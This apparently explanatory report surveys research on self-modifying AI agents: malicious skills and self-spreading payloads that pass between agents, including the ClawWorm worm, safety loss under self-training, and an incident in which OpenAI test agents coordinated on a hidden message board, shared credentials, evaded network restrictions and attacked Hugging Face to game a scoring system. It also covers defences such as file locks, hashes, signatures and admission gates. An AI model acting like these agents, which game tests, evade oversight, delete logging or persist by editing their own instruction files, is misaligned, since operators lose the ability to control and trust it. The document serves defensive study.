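Skills can be riskier than notes because they may contain code that the agent will run again. Shao and colleagues gave agents pairs of similar tasks. The first was harmless and led the agent to write a tool, such as one for unpacking archives. In the second, careless use of that tool could do damage, for instance by letting an archive overwrite system files. Across eight models, agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. In about half of these the tool was flawed, and in the others the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks.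 Some of this is ordinary insecure programming, which happens without reuse, but an agent that saves a flawed tool repeats the mistake when it uses the tool again.

Agents were also poor at rejecting bad code from outside. Shao and colleagues created 371 samples by hiding malicious code in popular GitHub projects, then asked agents to turn them into tools. The most cautious of six models refused 7.3% of the time. An explicit instruction to check for safety raised that to 69.0%.

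A skill can also preserve harm that a user once asked for. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a coding agent to set up an automatic step that sends local configuration files to an outside address, and to save this as the standard setup. The agent turns it into a skill. Many tasks later, someone asks only for the standard setup, and the agent again installs the step that sends out the files. For this to happen, the agent must write the unsafe procedure into a skill, retrieve that skill for a later task, and follow it.

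The researchers tested each step with 25 sequences of 21 tasks. Nine malicious tasks alternated in blocks of three with nine harmless ones, and each sequence ended with three harmless tasks in a new session. Between tasks, the researchers wiped everything except the skill library, so any lasting change had to come from the skills. They tested 21 combinations of an agent (Claude Code, Codex, Hermes or OpenClaw) and a method for turning experience into skills, all using the model MiniMax-M2.7. All 21 wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the new session, and 15 caused harm there, in up to 30.7% of tasks. Agents that saved no skills caused almost no harm.

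Malicious tasks induced these failures. When Mao and colleagues replaced them with harmless ones, average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. But an attacker may not need many attempts. In two combinations studied more closely, three malicious tasks raised the harm rate from 16.0% to 35.3%, and six more raised it only to 41.3%. The starting figure of 16.0% is hard to reconcile with the 1.5% average, so the increase is better evidence than the levels.

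Saving skills also made agents better at harmless tasks in 15 of the 21 combinations. An operator who compares methods only by how useful they make the agent could therefore choose a dangerous one.

Mao and colleagues propose a remedy, SafeEvolve, which intervenes when an agent writes a skill and when it looks for one to use. At the writing stage, a critic estimates the skill's risk and marks unsafe passages. A separate component may delete or narrow those passages, but it cannot add anything. When the agent later searches the library, SafeEvolve ranks skills by both usefulness and risk. If a task ends in harm, SafeEvolve counts it against every skill the agent retrieved for that task, and it stops using skills linked to too many harmful tasks. A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, accepts a repaired skill only if it still works on a set of harmless tasks.

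The researchers compared both versions with other protections on OpenClaw. SecureClaw audits an installation and hardens it according to fixed rules, while ClawKeeper adds safety skills, plugins and a separate program that watches the agent. They also ran a version of SafeEvolve that considered only usefulness.

| Protection | Harm in the new session | Harmless tasks completed in the new session |
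|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| SafeEvolve, usefulness only | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| ClawKeeper | 7.3% | 59.3% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 5.3% | 52.0% |
| SecureClaw | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0% | 40.7% |

SafeEvolve has the lowest harm rate but also completes the fewest harmless tasks. Its advantage over SecureClaw is tiny, at one fewer harmful run out of 150. The version that ignored safety achieved most of the reduction while making the agent considerably more useful, which suggests that weeding out poor skills removes many unsafe ones. SafeEvolve reduces how often agents retrieve unsafe skills much more than any of the alternatives, from 35.3% of tasks with no protection to 8.7%. It hardly affects the original malicious tasks, which still succeeded 66.0% of the time, compared with 70.4% before, so its benefit lies in keeping agents from repeating unsafe behaviour after it succeeds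 once.

Deleting a malicious skill may come too late if the agent has already copied from it. *EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents that read similar skills from a library before writing a new one for each task. The researchers placed eight malicious skills among 232 ordinary ones. The agents could not run the malicious skills but could imitate them. Across six models and 153 tasks drawn from SWE-bench, agents copied the malicious pattern into a new skill on 20.3% to 41.8% of tasks, and nearly all of the copies ran. The library ended up with 4.9 to 9.0 times as many malicious skills as the researchers had planted.

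The planted skills had features that encouraged copying. When Wu and colleagues removed these features and left only the malicious code, DeepSeek-V4-Pro still reproduced it on 11.1% of tasks. The setup also favoured the attack, because it asked for a new tool every time and the researchers had selected tasks that suited the planted skills. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate was 25.8% on all 500 tasks in the set, compared with 41.8% on the selected tasks.

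The researchers then withdrew the planted skills after the first round and let the agents continue for five more, replacing half of the library each time. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, the rate of copying rose to 68%, sustained entirely by skills that the agent had written itself. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M2.7, it dropped back to the baseline at once. DeepSeek had been the most likely to copy, but the skills it wrote were so specific to one task that later tasks never retrieved them. Qwen's were general enough that later tasks kept retrieving them. This matches the threshold model, with later tasks in place of contacts, because even a high chance of copying can't sustain the behaviour if no later task retrieves the skill.

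A short system prompt instruction discouraging this kind of copying reduced the rate to at most 6.7%, without a significant loss in completed tasks. Wu and colleagues describe it as a soft control that depends on the model. Existing detectors did worse. One that did catch the malicious skills also flagged 47% of the harmless ones, which would make it impractical for deciding which skills to admit.

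### Weights

When a model trains itself, it can lose safety behaviour even if nothing in the training data is harmful. Shao and colleagues examined models from several self-training projects. In one, Absolute-Zero, a model invents coding problems, solves them, and learns from the results. In another, AgentGen, a model creates simulated environments and planning tasks to train on. Every model the researchers tested from these two projects scored lower on safety tests after self-training.

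The researchers also repeated the Absolute-Zero training for 200 steps, measuring safety every ten steps. Safety declined gradually throughout, unlike the sudden collapse they had seen with memory. A gradual decline gives an operator more chances to notice, as long as each test compares the model with the original and not just the previous step.

Some of the Absolute-Zero models started as base models, which have not been trained in the usual way to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They had fewer trained safeguards to lose, so their decline is weaker evidence. SEAgent, which operates a computer through its screen and trains on tasks designed around its recent failures, is stronger evidence. It refused harmful instructions and avoided clicking on phishing websites before self-training, but afterwards it carried out such instructions and no longer avoided the websites.

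Shao and colleagues gave one Absolute-Zero model a short round of safety training after its self-training, but this undid little of the damage. The share of safe answers rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. Restoring the earlier weights would remove the damage but also discard whatever the model had learned since.

Developers in these projects set out to make models train themselves, but an agent might also change its model when nobody intended it to. *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* (Collins, 2026) reports that Irregular, an AI testing lab, saw agents switch models without a human telling them to, and that one agent was able to modify its own underlying model. One report cannot establish how common this is, but it suggests that an operator should control access to the model, and to the choice of model, even when nobody has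 asked the agent to change either.

### Instructions

In Roesner and Kohno's experiments, the agents in SICA and Hyperagents picked up the habit of disabling certificate checks by adding a written rule to their own prompts. Both models applied the rule more broadly than it required. In SICA, Sonnet 4.5 wrote that code should offer a way to disable the check "when needed", then disabled it on every ordinary task. A reviewer might have found the rule reasonable, so an operator has to test how an agent applies a new rule as well as reading it.

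An agent that runs out of room in its context during a long task may continue from a summary of its own work. Few operators would think of this summary as an instruction file, but it can also carry instructions. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had written instructions unrelated to the task into such summaries. This failure was spontaneous, but OpenAI observed no resulting change in behaviour, so it is weaker evidence of danger than the other cases. The summary normally lasts only as long as the task, so this falls just short of self-modification. If the agent saves the summary to memory, or another agent uses it to take over the work, the instructions can outlast the task.

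## How unsafe behaviour passes from one agent to another

One agent's summary can pass a stray instruction to another agent once, but a behaviour that keeps spreading after each session ends has to go through four steps in every agent it reaches: the agent receives it in a message, file or skill, stores it somewhere that outlasts the session, reloads it in a later session, and passes it on. For example, a coding agent might install the scan-skipping skill, load it the next day and recommend it to a teammate. Limits on code sharing act on receiving and passing on, while limits on self-modification act on storing and reloading.

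Papadopoulos and colleagues tested this cycle with "mind viruses", their term for ideas or goals that spread because the agents that adopt them pass them on. In their experiments, each agent had to choose to keep the text and repeat it, whereas in some earlier self-copying attacks, such as Prompt Infection, the memory system stored incoming text automatically.

The researchers used a process modelled on natural selection to find texts that would spread. Over many rounds, a language model, Kimi K2.5, wrote most of the candidates and revised the ones that spread best. The results therefore indicate what a persistent attacker might achieve, but not how often such ideas would arise on their own.

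### A team of six coding agents

One of the six agents started with the idea in its system prompt and could only send private messages. Its five teammates worked through a list of programming tasks and kept private memory files. At the end of the session, they learned their context was about to disappear and had one more chance to write down what mattered to them. Another model then scored each memory file from 0 to 3. The researchers counted an agent as infected only if its file scored 3, which meant the file clearly argued for the idea.

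Papadopoulos and colleagues tested two fairly harmless ideas, concern for whales and for the welfare of AI systems, and two harmful ones, the supremacy of AI over humans and the dominance of one country. The harmless ideas spread among agents running on almost every model. AI supremacy spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4.

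Adopting an idea also changed what the agents did. In one trial, agents on Haiku 4.5 planned a project to translate whale calls and wrote code for it. In trials of the AI supremacy idea, agents on Gemini 3 Flash gave up their tasks and altered start-up files so the message would persist. Truly harmful actions were rare, and agents sent requests to an internal service of the cloud provider in only 1 trial in 20. Agents often discussed converting or "purging" teammates that had not joined, even when both sides of the conversation had started without the idea.

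The first agent did much of the spreading itself. When the researchers allowed it to contact only one teammate, who could contact the rest, far fewer agents adopted the idea, because the idea rarely spread beyond that teammate. These trials are therefore better evidence of how one persuasive agent spreads an idea when it can contact everyone than of how an idea passes along a long chain of agents.

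### A chain of agents that lose their context

To study longer chains, Papadopoulos and colleagues gave each agent its own sandbox, modelled on OpenClaw, with an empty memory file and an instruction file that the agent could edit. They put the payload, the text that carries the idea, into one agent's instruction file and connected that agent to a clean one. Each agent had ten turns, during which the two could exchange messages. The researchers then erased the conversation, so that only an agent's files could carry the infection forward, and reactivated any newly infected agent and connected it to another clean one.

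An agent counted as infected if its files contained the payload's message and directions likely to make it spread the message further. The researchers ran a fixed number of encounters at each hop and divided them among the agents infected at the previous hop. The proportion of encounters that led to infection is an estimate of *p*, the chance of transmission per contact.

Four payloads each carried instructions for a specific action. The mildest action was to create a file advertising a cryptocurrency, another was to silently change how a version-control program marked files, and the two most dangerous were to delete a user's files and to run an installation script from an unknown source. All four payloads spread among agents on both Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and their infection rates stayed roughly constant after a small drop at the second hop. A payload designed to leak secrets never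 spread on Haiku 4.5 and had only some success on Gemini 3 Flash.

Some agents inspected the script before running it and so did not follow the installation payload exactly, but they still passed the payload on. An operator who looks only for the harmful action would miss these agents.

### How the content changes on the way

Ideologies were harder to preserve than specific actions. When Papadopoulos and colleagues moved six payloads from the coding team to the chain, three lasted ten hops, but the agents expressed little of the original ideology, and less as the chain went on. The researchers then selected new payloads in the chain itself. Some kept their ideology largely intact, while others continued to spread after losing most of it. One payload about AI rights became a practice of agents acknowledging one another. Another, about American dominance, became a concern with the processors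 and operating system the agents ran on.

The content drifted partly because agents merged it with their existing instructions, and partly because each agent reworded it. The infection rate did not fall as the original ideology faded, so an operator who searches only for the original idea could conclude that an outbreak is over when only its content has changed. The successful payloads countered this drift by including a request that recipients copy them word for word.

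In a longer test, the researchers ran the four action payloads for 20 hops and deleted everything except the instruction file between hops. All four reached the end, two of them considerably changed. The researchers then tested the surviving versions in 50 encounters each, and some spread better than the originals. Successful changes included softer wording and a note crediting a named agent with introducing the text. Nobody had chosen these changes, so the experiment gives some support to the evolutionary argument, though it was small and keeping only the instruction file made inheritance unusually easy.

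Many payloads also shared a style, with talk of consciousness, persistence, resonance and protocols. This style is an unreliable sign of infection, because Kimi K2.5 wrote in it even before any selection and some payloads spread well without it. A filter based on style would miss those payloads.

### Why the storage place matters

The most useful result for an operator concerns where infected agents stored the payload. Papadopoulos and colleagues grouped transmission attempts by whether the infected agent had stored it in its instruction file or in ordinary files.

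| Where the carrier stored the payload | Share of attempts | Next agent infected | Carrier failed to spread it | Recipient did not take it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Ordinary files | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

An agent sees a payload in its instruction file as soon as it starts running, whereas agents that had stored the payload elsewhere often missed or dismissed it.

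The table allows a rough calculation of how many contacts an outbreak needs. The average chance of transmission, weighted by the share of attempts, is

0.88 × 0.55 + 0.12 × 0.17 ≈ 0.50.

Since R = c × p, the behaviour spreads only if each affected agent has more than 1/*p* contacts before someone cleans it. That threshold is about two contacts at the average rate of 0.50 and about six at the lower rate of 0.17. In a fleet where each affected agent has four contacts, R would be about 2 at the average rate and 0.68 at the lower one. With ten contacts, which could happen in a fleet that shares one busy library, R would exceed 1 even at the lower rate.

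Most of the difference between the two groups arises at the reloading step. Carriers that used the instruction file tried to spread the payload 77% of the time, compared with about 32% for carriers that used ordinary files. When they tried, the instruction-file carriers succeeded about 71% of the time and the ordinary-file carriers a little over half the time. If the ordinary-file carriers had tried as often as the instruction-file carriers, their overall success rate would have been around 42% instead of 17%.

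The data do not show that locking the instruction file would lower *p* from 0.50 to 0.17, because each agent chose for itself where to put the payload. Agents that chose an ordinary file may have been less convinced by the payload, or may have received a weaker version, and would then have spread it less wherever they put it. The two groups may also contain different proportions of each model, since Haiku 4.5 was less likely than Gemini 3 Flash to edit its instruction file.

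The payloads had also evolved in agents whose instruction files were writable. For the action payloads, the selection procedure gave 2 points when a recipient stored the text in its instruction file and 1.5 when it used another file. An attacker facing locked instruction files would select for different payloads. These might work like some of the ideological payloads for Haiku 4.5, which got round the model's reluctance by having each agent create additional files and share them.

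The true rate could also be lower. The recipients behind the 17% figure could still write the payload into their own instruction files, and some of them might not have stored it at all if every instruction file had been locked.

None of the seven set-ups the researchers compared made the instruction file read-only. The 20-hop test came closest, but it did the reverse, removing every file except the instruction file. It shows that an instruction file is enough to sustain a chain, but not that a chain needs one. A direct test would make the file read-only for a random half of the agents, then let the payloads evolve again under that restriction.

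### What made agents resist

Resistance depended heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to the action payloads. Even when it started with a payload in its instruction file, it removed the text and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro also resisted strongly, but less so when its instruction file was blank. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Haiku 4.5, so a more capable model is not necessarily safer. Papadopoulos and colleagues selected their payloads on Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which may make other models look safer than they are. They also ran a separate selection against Sonnet 4.6, but it failed.

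Agents with a blank instruction file were easier to infect than those with a defined role. Agents with work to do spread payloads less, mainly because carriers focused on their project files and did not pass the payload on. This protection is weak because it depends on the agent staying busy.

The most effective defence was a short warning in the instruction file that some other agents carried self-spreading ideas, with an instruction to refuse any request to do something and pass the request on. This stopped the action payloads completely. In many cases, the warned agent also persuaded its infected partner to remove the payload from its instruction file. In the threshold model, the warning therefore lowers the chance of transmission and raises the recovery rate.

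The researchers tried to defeat the warning by running their selection procedure against it on Haiku 4.5. After 15 generations and more than 150 payloads, none had spread beyond one hop. Only one payload still spread a single hop, and it did so about 5% of the time.

This is encouraging, but the warning works by making agents suspicious of requests to spread something. The scan-skipping skill contains no such request, and agents would share it because it saves time. The warning might also fail against subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text that seems unrelated to that trait. And agents can edit the instruction file that contains the warning, so they may delete it when they rewrite the file. Making the file read-only would at least prevent that.

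### A simulated social network

Papadopoulos and colleagues also tested a setting where a payload spreads less easily than in direct conversation between two agents. They built a private copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and had six agents fill it with posts. To spread, a payload had to get an agent that read a post to store the message in its files. After the researchers wiped that agent's context, the stored message had to get the agent to write a new post that would infect the next reader.

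No payload spread through posts from one agent to the next twice in a row, even when the payload was harmless and the agents had blank instruction files. Some posts infected a first agent, but that agent's own post mixed the message with other topics on the site and infected no one else. Agents were also more suspicious of posts than of direct messages.

The researchers had more success when they added a conventional program. If an agent ran the installation script, the script overwrote the agent's instruction file, so the agent no longer had to be persuasive or copy anything accurately. This version completed one hop about 60% of the time with Gemini 3 Flash and about 5% of the time with GPT-5.4, and it did not work with Haiku 4.5. The researchers did not test further hops. An effective lock on the instruction file would block the overwriting that made this attack work.

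They also searched about 700,000 posts from the real Moltbook, after removing a spam campaign. Roughly 2,000 posts, from about 400 authors, appeared to be attempts to start a mind virus. A few agents produced nearly all the posts in each cluster, and activity in the most prominent one stopped soon after those agents stopped posting. Some other agents had followed the instructions, but there was no sign that they had passed the idea on. A campaign for an invented religion lasted slightly longer, though people may have spread it by bringing their agents to the site.

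Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that mind viruses are a real but currently limited threat, partly because attackers usually have easier options. In many current agent teams, compromising one agent already gives an attacker access to the whole machine, and on a social network an attacker can simply post the message many times. Self-spreading messages would become more useful to attackers if companies gave important permissions to agents that outsiders could reach only through several other agents.

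### ClawWorm

Another experiment, which used OpenClaw itself and a more insistent attack, found much higher rates of spread. In *ClawWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) set up several unmodified OpenClaw agents on a private network and infected one. That agent then tried to make another agent write the payload into AGENTS.md, the file of operating rules. The payload included an action to perform at every start and a standing rule to pass the payload on. The attacking agent had up to three attempts, each with up to eight turns of conversation.

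The researchers tested three routes. The infected agent could send a link to a web page containing the payload, recommend a malicious skill from ClawHub (OpenClaw's public skill marketplace), or write out the instructions in a message. They tested each route with three harmful actions and four models, running 50 trials of each combination, or 1,800 in all. A trial succeeded only if the victim stored the payload, carried it out after a restart and passed it on during an ordinary conversation.

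The attack succeeded in 64.5% of trials. The malicious skill worked best, at 81%, compared with 59% for direct instructions and 54% for the web page. GLM-5 resisted direct instructions and web pages fairly well, but the skill succeeded against it 90% of the time. A model that resists direct instructions may therefore still follow the same instructions when they arrive as a skill.

| Model | Stored the payload | Carried it out | Passed it on | All three steps | All three, first attempt only |
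|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 96% | 89% | 95% | 84% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92% | 85% | 89% | 78% | 54% |
| GLM-5 | 64% | 61% | 63% | 56% | 48% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 65% | 48% | 55% | 40% | 22% |

Kimi-K2.5 often stored the payload but refused to carry out the harmful action. It passed the payload on more often than it carried out the action. Zhang and colleagues call such agents asymptomatic carriers. A filter that blocks dangerous commands protects the carrier's own machine but leaves the next agent exposed.

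With Kimi-K2.5, allowing the attacker up to three attempts instead of one also nearly doubled the success rate. An operator could reduce the advantage of retrying by limiting how often one agent may send another the same request.

In Zhang and colleagues' trials, success ranged from 59% to 71% across the three harmful actions, with 600 trials of each. This suggests that success depends partly on what the payload does, although they argue that it depends entirely on the route. The content seems to matter less here than in the mind virus experiments, perhaps because all three payloads used the neutral language of routine maintenance.

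In 90 further trials, the stored payload was still in the agent's file after five restarts every time. The researchers also followed 90 chains for up to five hops. The payload lasted an average of 4.8 hops when spread through skills, 4.1 through web pages and 3.0 through direct instructions. Each agent had to rewrite the direct instructions, which became vaguer and less authoritative, while the other two routes delivered the same file every time. These chains appear to have used Minimax-M2.5, the most susceptible model, so the results are closer to a worst case than an average.

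The researchers then projected how the worm would spread among 40,000 agents that each contacted five others per cycle. They multiplied five by the success rate, which gave an R of 4.2 for Minimax-M2.5 and 2.0 for Kimi-K2.5. Even with only one contact per cycle and an R of 0.645, the simulated worm eventually infected every agent. This does not contradict the threshold model, because their R counts new infections per cycle and they assumed that nobody ever cleaned an agent. At that rate, an agent that stays infected for ten cycles would infect about six others. The projection therefore mainly supports finding and restoring infected agents.

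Real outbreaks would probably spread more slowly. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their test channels had no other traffic to distract the agents and no people who might notice a suspicious request. The agents also used OpenClaw's default settings, which some owners tighten.

They propose four defences but did not test them:

- The model would treat text from other agents as less authoritative than text from the owner.
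- Every change to the configuration file would pass a scan for self-copying instructions and carry a cryptographic tag tied to the owner. At each start, the system would reject a file without a valid tag and load a known good version.
- A separate program, rather than the model, would decide whether to allow risky actions, and some would need a person's approval.
- The skill marketplace would analyse submissions, verify who published them and run skills with restricted permissions.

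The check on the configuration file would break the cycle at the storing and reloading steps, so it could also stop asymptomatic carriers. The marketplace controls address the most effective route of spread, but they depend on recognising bad skills, which no checker can do perfectly.

### The Hugging Face incident

Researchers started the infections in both of these studies, but nobody had asked the OpenAI agents behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face to share their methods with one another. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws, with reduced safeguards to measure what the models could do. According to Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the unauthorised message board eventually took part in the activity against Hugging Face.

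The agents communicated through Artifactory, a server from which they could install software packages. They had begun leaving notes for one another there during training runs in May. OpenAI took the server offline and rebuilt it in early July, but on July 8 agents began writing messages in folder names. One agent set up the main message board, and more than 50 others found it within hours. They used it to share tools, research and login credentials, and to divide large problems into smaller jobs.

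Many agents turned to cheating because they believed their tasks were impossible. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the attack on Hugging Face became part of their research into how to exploit the scoring system. Wanting to pass the test was therefore enough to draw hundreds of agents into attacking an outside company, even without a shared hostile aim.

The incident followed the same cycle as a mind virus, except that the messages were stored on the board itself, where any visiting agent could pick them up. Making each agent's instruction file read-only would not have interrupted this cycle. OpenAI would have had to close the channel, but its rebuilt server still allowed agents to write something that others could read. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also claims that the guardrails in the company's public products would have detected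 the activity as unsafe. This is the company's own assessment, and it concerns detection rather than isolation.

### Did the behaviour spread or start separately?

The number of agents involved does not show that they influenced one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a single internal research model. Agents with the same weights, facing the same kind of test and the same apparently impossible tasks, might each have decided to cheat on their own. If so, limits on sharing would not have stopped the 1,200 agents from trying to cheat separately.

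Several details do point to spread. An agent could not have invented another agent's stolen credentials, so it must have got them from somewhere, and they were available on the board. Shivam reports that one coordinating agent issued hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and that recipients often delegated parts of the work to others. In a sample of 30 runs, nine agents had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Even if this small sample was random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 48%. But this counts only one coordinator, so the share of agents that took work from any other agent may have been higher.

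Agents in contact with the board also responded differently to pressure from the group. Mother Jones describes one whose reasoning included the line "We should obey collective". It delayed at first, but the others apparently convinced it to try an experiment that made its own run fail. This is better evidence of influence than two agents making the same choice, because the agent acted against its own success on the test. A passage quoted on the LessWrong page *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* describes another agent that refused to take part after concluding that a fellow agent had probably uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face.

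The inclination to cheat most plausibly arose separately in many agents, while agents used the board to spread particular methods and recruit others for the attack. If so, limiting code sharing would have made the agents much less capable as a group without making any of them more honest. A developer could measure the two effects by running the same model on the same tasks in a closed network, with and without a shared board, and comparing how many agents attempt an attack.

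The investigation leaves some room for doubt. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to examine only July 7 to 13. The agents had begun leaving notes in May, so evidence of how the habit started would probably fall outside that period. Wijk and colleagues also used GPT-5.6 Sol to search the records, although it was one of the models involved. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous" and said that the agents' own reasoning often swayed it. The analysis may therefore rely too heavily on some agents' explanations of why they joined.

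Agents have also used unapproved channels other than the message board. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had shared files without approval. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes a further case, in which outside researchers found about 18,000 posts on public websites, mostly on an old German-language wiki. In these posts, agents shared answers and ways around their restrictions. The researchers infer that the agents belonged to OpenAI from their names and network addresses.

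On the wiki, one agent posted a technique for getting around network restrictions, and 14 minutes later another reported using it successfully. The timing suggests that the second agent learned the technique from the post, although its report is the only evidence that the technique worked. Many of the agents had to answer questions that others had already answered, which made sharing especially useful. A developer could weaken the incentive to share by giving each agent different questions, even before finding every channel the agents might use to communicate.

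## Restricting what an agent may change about itself

Giving agents different questions makes sharing less useful, but a single agent can still find a shortcut and save it. Suppose one of the fleet's 99 coding agents tries to install a quick-release skill whose script skips the security scan, and to add a line to its instruction file telling it to prefer that skill. With ordinary write access, it can make both changes itself. To turn them into requests that can be refused, the operator has to remove the agent's write access to those files and let a separate program, the admission gate, make the changes it approves.

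*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent built this way and applied in October 2026 to fourteen problems, mostly in mathematics and computing. Everything the agent may change about itself is in a "genome", which includes its prompts, tools, skills, a playbook of lessons and the procedure for proposing changes. The agent cannot write to the kernel, which includes the scoring programs, the hidden test data, the version history, the spending limits and the gate. Ganesan's rule is that an agent may edit whatever it could legitimately want to change, but nothing that would let it alter its own grade.

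### Locking the files

Setting a file's permissions to read-only gives weak protection, because an agent running under the account that owns the file can usually change them back. The protection is stronger if the operating system makes the whole folder read-only for everything in the agent's sandbox, regardless of who owns the files.

In *Dynamic Malicious Skills in Agentic AI*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested such a lock against an attack they had designed. The attacker publishes a skill whose code is harmless, so a scan of the code finds nothing. But the skill's text file contains instructions for the agent to rewrite the code before running it. Prompts borrowed from an earlier attack never worked. The researchers succeeded by presenting the edit as a set-up step, naming the exact script to change, and wrapping the text in tags that imitated instructions from the platform. In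 one comparison, removing the tags cut the success rate from 31.1% to 7.8%.

The attack worked in 18.7% of attempts with Qwen3-8B, 43.7% with GPT-5 and 19.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged across twelve kinds of harm. Claude's results varied widely between kinds of harm. It added code that slowed the system's responses in 82% of attempts but never added code to download a remote program.

Chen and colleagues then compared the read-only lock with a system prompt that forbade changes to skills, testing both defences on 300 skills with Qwen3.6-35B.

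| Malicious change | No defence | System prompt | Read-only lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing responses | 72.7% | 47.0% | 0% |
| Hijacking the processor | 65.0% | 21.0% | 0% |
| Hiding private data in a local folder | 37.0% | 32.0% | 0% |
| Average of all twelve | 41.6% | 21.4% | 0% |

They also tested two programs that look for injected instructions. PromptArmor missed 85.8% of the malicious skills. DataSentinel missed only 2.5%, but it flagged 56% of the harmless skills. The lock avoids this trade-off because it doesn't have to recognise an attack.

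An agent could get round the lock by copying a skill to another folder and editing the copy, so Chen and colleagues added a monitor that blocks copying. An agent that has read a script could also write a changed version from scratch, and it is less clear that the monitor would catch this. The test used the standard attack, which had not been adapted to the lock, so a determined attacker might succeed more than 0% of the time.

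In the fleet example, the operator has to lock the whole folder from which the scaffold loads skills, because if only the existing release skill were locked, the agent could write a new skill beside it. The operator also has to give the agent a separate drafts folder that the scaffold never loads. The quick-release skill then starts as a draft and has no effect until the gate moves it into the locked folder.

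### Checking that nothing has changed

Locks can fail, and people misconfigure them, so operators also check that protected files are still the ones they approved. They usually do this with a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. Nobody knows a practical way to create two different files with the same hash under SHA-256, a common method. If a settings file contains only the character 1, which means that the scan is on, and an agent changes it to 0, the file's hash will no longer match the approved one.

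| File contents | First 16 of the 64 characters in the SHA-256 hash |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6b86b273ff34fce1 |
| 0 | 5feceb66ffc86f38 |

Changing one byte of a file, even a file of a million bytes, produces a hash that looks unrelated to the original. Comparing the hashes shows that the file changed, but not whether the change matters. The Infinity Machine follows an equally strict rule. If a proposed edit changes even one byte of a protected file, the kernel rejects it before running any tests.

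A hash is useful only if the agent cannot also replace the recorded value. This condition can fail in NemoClaw, NVIDIA's software for running OpenClaw and other agents in a sandbox. NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Best Practices* describes a default in which the agent can write to the folder that holds OpenClaw's configuration and also owns the file that contains the hash. An agent could therefore edit its configuration and record a new hash to match. Yet NVIDIA's *What's the safest way to run a self-evolving AI coding agent* (2026) describes the same folder as "immutable, hash-verified" and cites the company's own technical documentation as the source.

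In that default state, NemoClaw starts even if the hash is wrong. A wrong hash prevents it from starting only if the operator has made the hash file read-only and transferred its ownership to the administrator account. NVIDIA recommends locking the configuration for sensitive work but considers the writable default appropriate for development. It warns that an agent with write access could redirect its model requests to an attacker's server. The configuration's owner depends on which agent software is running, according to a newer NVIDIA guide, *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs*. An operator should therefore test the lock by trying to change a protected file from inside the sandbox.

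With signatures, the operator doesn't need to store a trusted hash for every file. The operator signs each approved file with a private key kept outside the sandbox, and a start-up program checks the signature with the matching public key. The agent can read the public key but cannot use it to sign anything. ClawWorm proposes a tag for OpenClaw's configuration file that relies on the same idea. A signature proves only that someone with the key approved the file. An old version of a file keeps its valid signature even after the operator finds a flaw in that version, so the start-up program must also check the version number.

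An agent that could alter the checking program could get past it without forging anything. Verified start-up addresses this by starting with a small component that nothing in the sandbox can change. That component checks the next one, which checks the one after it, and so on up to the agent's own files. If any check fails, the agent does not start.

NVIDIA's *What Is the Best Way to Version and Verify Security Configurations* (2026) describes how NemoClaw checks the hash of a package containing its security settings on every launch, and stops before creating the sandbox if the check fails. NVIDIA presents this as protection against someone editing the settings between approval and deployment. These claims come from NVIDIA, which makes NemoClaw, rather than from an independent test.

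A check at start-up cannot detect changes made afterwards. NemoClaw partly addresses this by recording each program's hash the first time it uses the network. If someone then replaces the program, NemoClaw blocks the replacement's network requests. An operator whose agents run for weeks could also repeat the start-up checks on a schedule.

### Protecting graders and credentials

An agent that can change its own grade can make almost any edit pass a test. Ganesan's kernel keeps the hidden test data and the real scoring programs out of the agents' sandboxes and runs their solutions in a fresh sandbox. It also records tool calls itself and never relies on agents' accounts of what they ran. The Darwin Gödel Machine lacked this last protection, and one of its agents removed the logging that a checker depended on. Ganesan saw no attempt to read hidden data or escape a sandbox, but did not systematically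 search the records for such attempts.

Credentials need similar protection, because an agent with an administrator's password could unlock the protected files. NemoClaw keeps the passwords for model providers outside the sandbox. For web searches, the agent's configuration contains a placeholder, which OpenShell, the software that enforces the sandbox's rules, replaces with the real key as the request leaves. An agent that copied all its files would not obtain the key, although it could still use it by sending requests through OpenShell.

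OpenClaw also has a gateway program, whose settings control things such as where model requests go. NemoClaw usually runs the gateway under a different user account from the agent, so that the agent can't stop it and restart it with altered settings. NVIDIA notes that this separation does not work if the sandbox starts without administrator rights. Another protection, which enforces file rules within Linux, silently switches off on older Linux versions. Two operators with the same product may therefore have quite different protection.

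### From request to decision

Hashes and locks suit files that should stay the same, but memory and skills are supposed to change. For these, the operator needs a gate that distinguishes acceptable changes from unacceptable ones. The Infinity Machine's gate works as follows:

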